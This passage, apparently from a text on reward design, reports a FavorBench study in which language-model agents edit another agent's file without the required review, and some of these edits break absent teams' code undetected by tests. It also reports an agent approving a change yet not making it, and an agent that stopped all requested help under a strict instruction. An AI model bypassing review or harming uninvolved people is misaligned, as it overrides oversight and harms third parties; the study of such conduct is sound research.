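This is evidence that an other-regarding term can fail people it leaves out, and that adding them sometimes helps. The evidence concerns influence instead of return, and none of the assistants had a self-regarding term, so we can only reason about what one would have done. An assistant that can move any box loses no ability when the bystander is trapped or frozen, so a self-regarding term would give it no reason to help. An assistant with a body might keep a corridor clear of boxes for its own use, but it could still block the corridor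 by standing in it.

### Favours at an absent team's expense

Language-model agents can leave people out in a similar way when they do each other favours. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein studied this in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) using FavorBench, a set of ten small, artificial code repositories. Two agents work on separate tasks in the same repository and share no reward. The requester needs a change to a file that belongs to the other agent, the owner. Such changes are supposed to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks.

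The owner can edit the file directly, and the researchers call it a favour when it makes the change for the requester without review. Other teams also use the repository but are not present to object. Half of the main tasks are traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's code. In one trap, the requester needs a new payment status. Inserting it in the middle of a numbered list would change the numbers of the later statuses, which another team relies on, but adding it at the end would be harmless. Every trap has a safe solution, but the tests the agents can run do not detect the damage from the obvious change.

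Across the four models tested, the owner did the favour in 46.9% of tasks. On trap tasks, 43.7% of these favours harmed an absent team. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash when the warm-up tasks contained no traps.

In another experiment with GPT-6 Luna, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the team's chat channel would lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. They also tried two kinds of feedback without a penalty. One listed the failed tests and the edited files responsible, and the other was more detailed and identified the exact change that caused the failure. Each condition covered 200 trap tasks, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

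| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Requester's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 141 |
| Feedback on tests and files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Feedback on the exact change | 174 | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and cut their share of all favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the owner also did fewer favours overall, and the requester completed 14 fewer tasks. Some of the lost help would have been harmless. In one task, the owner without the penalty made a single service keep its logs for longer, which affected nobody else. With the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal but did not carry it out, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer.

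Harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so in many cases the owner must have switched to a safer solution instead of refusing. The loss of help was therefore not the penalty's main effect. From the penalty, the agents could tell how many points they had lost but not which change had caused the loss. Feedback reduced harm by a similar amount without reducing help, which suggests that the agents also needed to know how their changes affected others.

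Choudhury and colleagues also told agents to make only the changes that their own task needed. This stopped the favours, but the requester could then complete none of its tasks. Keeping the reviewer available also stopped the favours in a run of 100 tasks, and the requester completed 93% of its tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer was available only for the warm-up.

The penalty resembles an other-regarding reward term that counts losses to the absent teams. But the agents read about the penalty in their instructions and were not trained on it, so the experiment does not show what they would learn from such a reward. The instructions also mentioned the absent teams, so part of the improvement may have come from reminding the agents that these teams existed.

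The study did not test a self-regarding term, which would have had little to measure because FavorBench resets the repository before every task. Breaking another team's code therefore never makes the owner's later tasks harder. In a real repository the damage would remain, and a self-regarding term could count it if the owner later needed the broken code.
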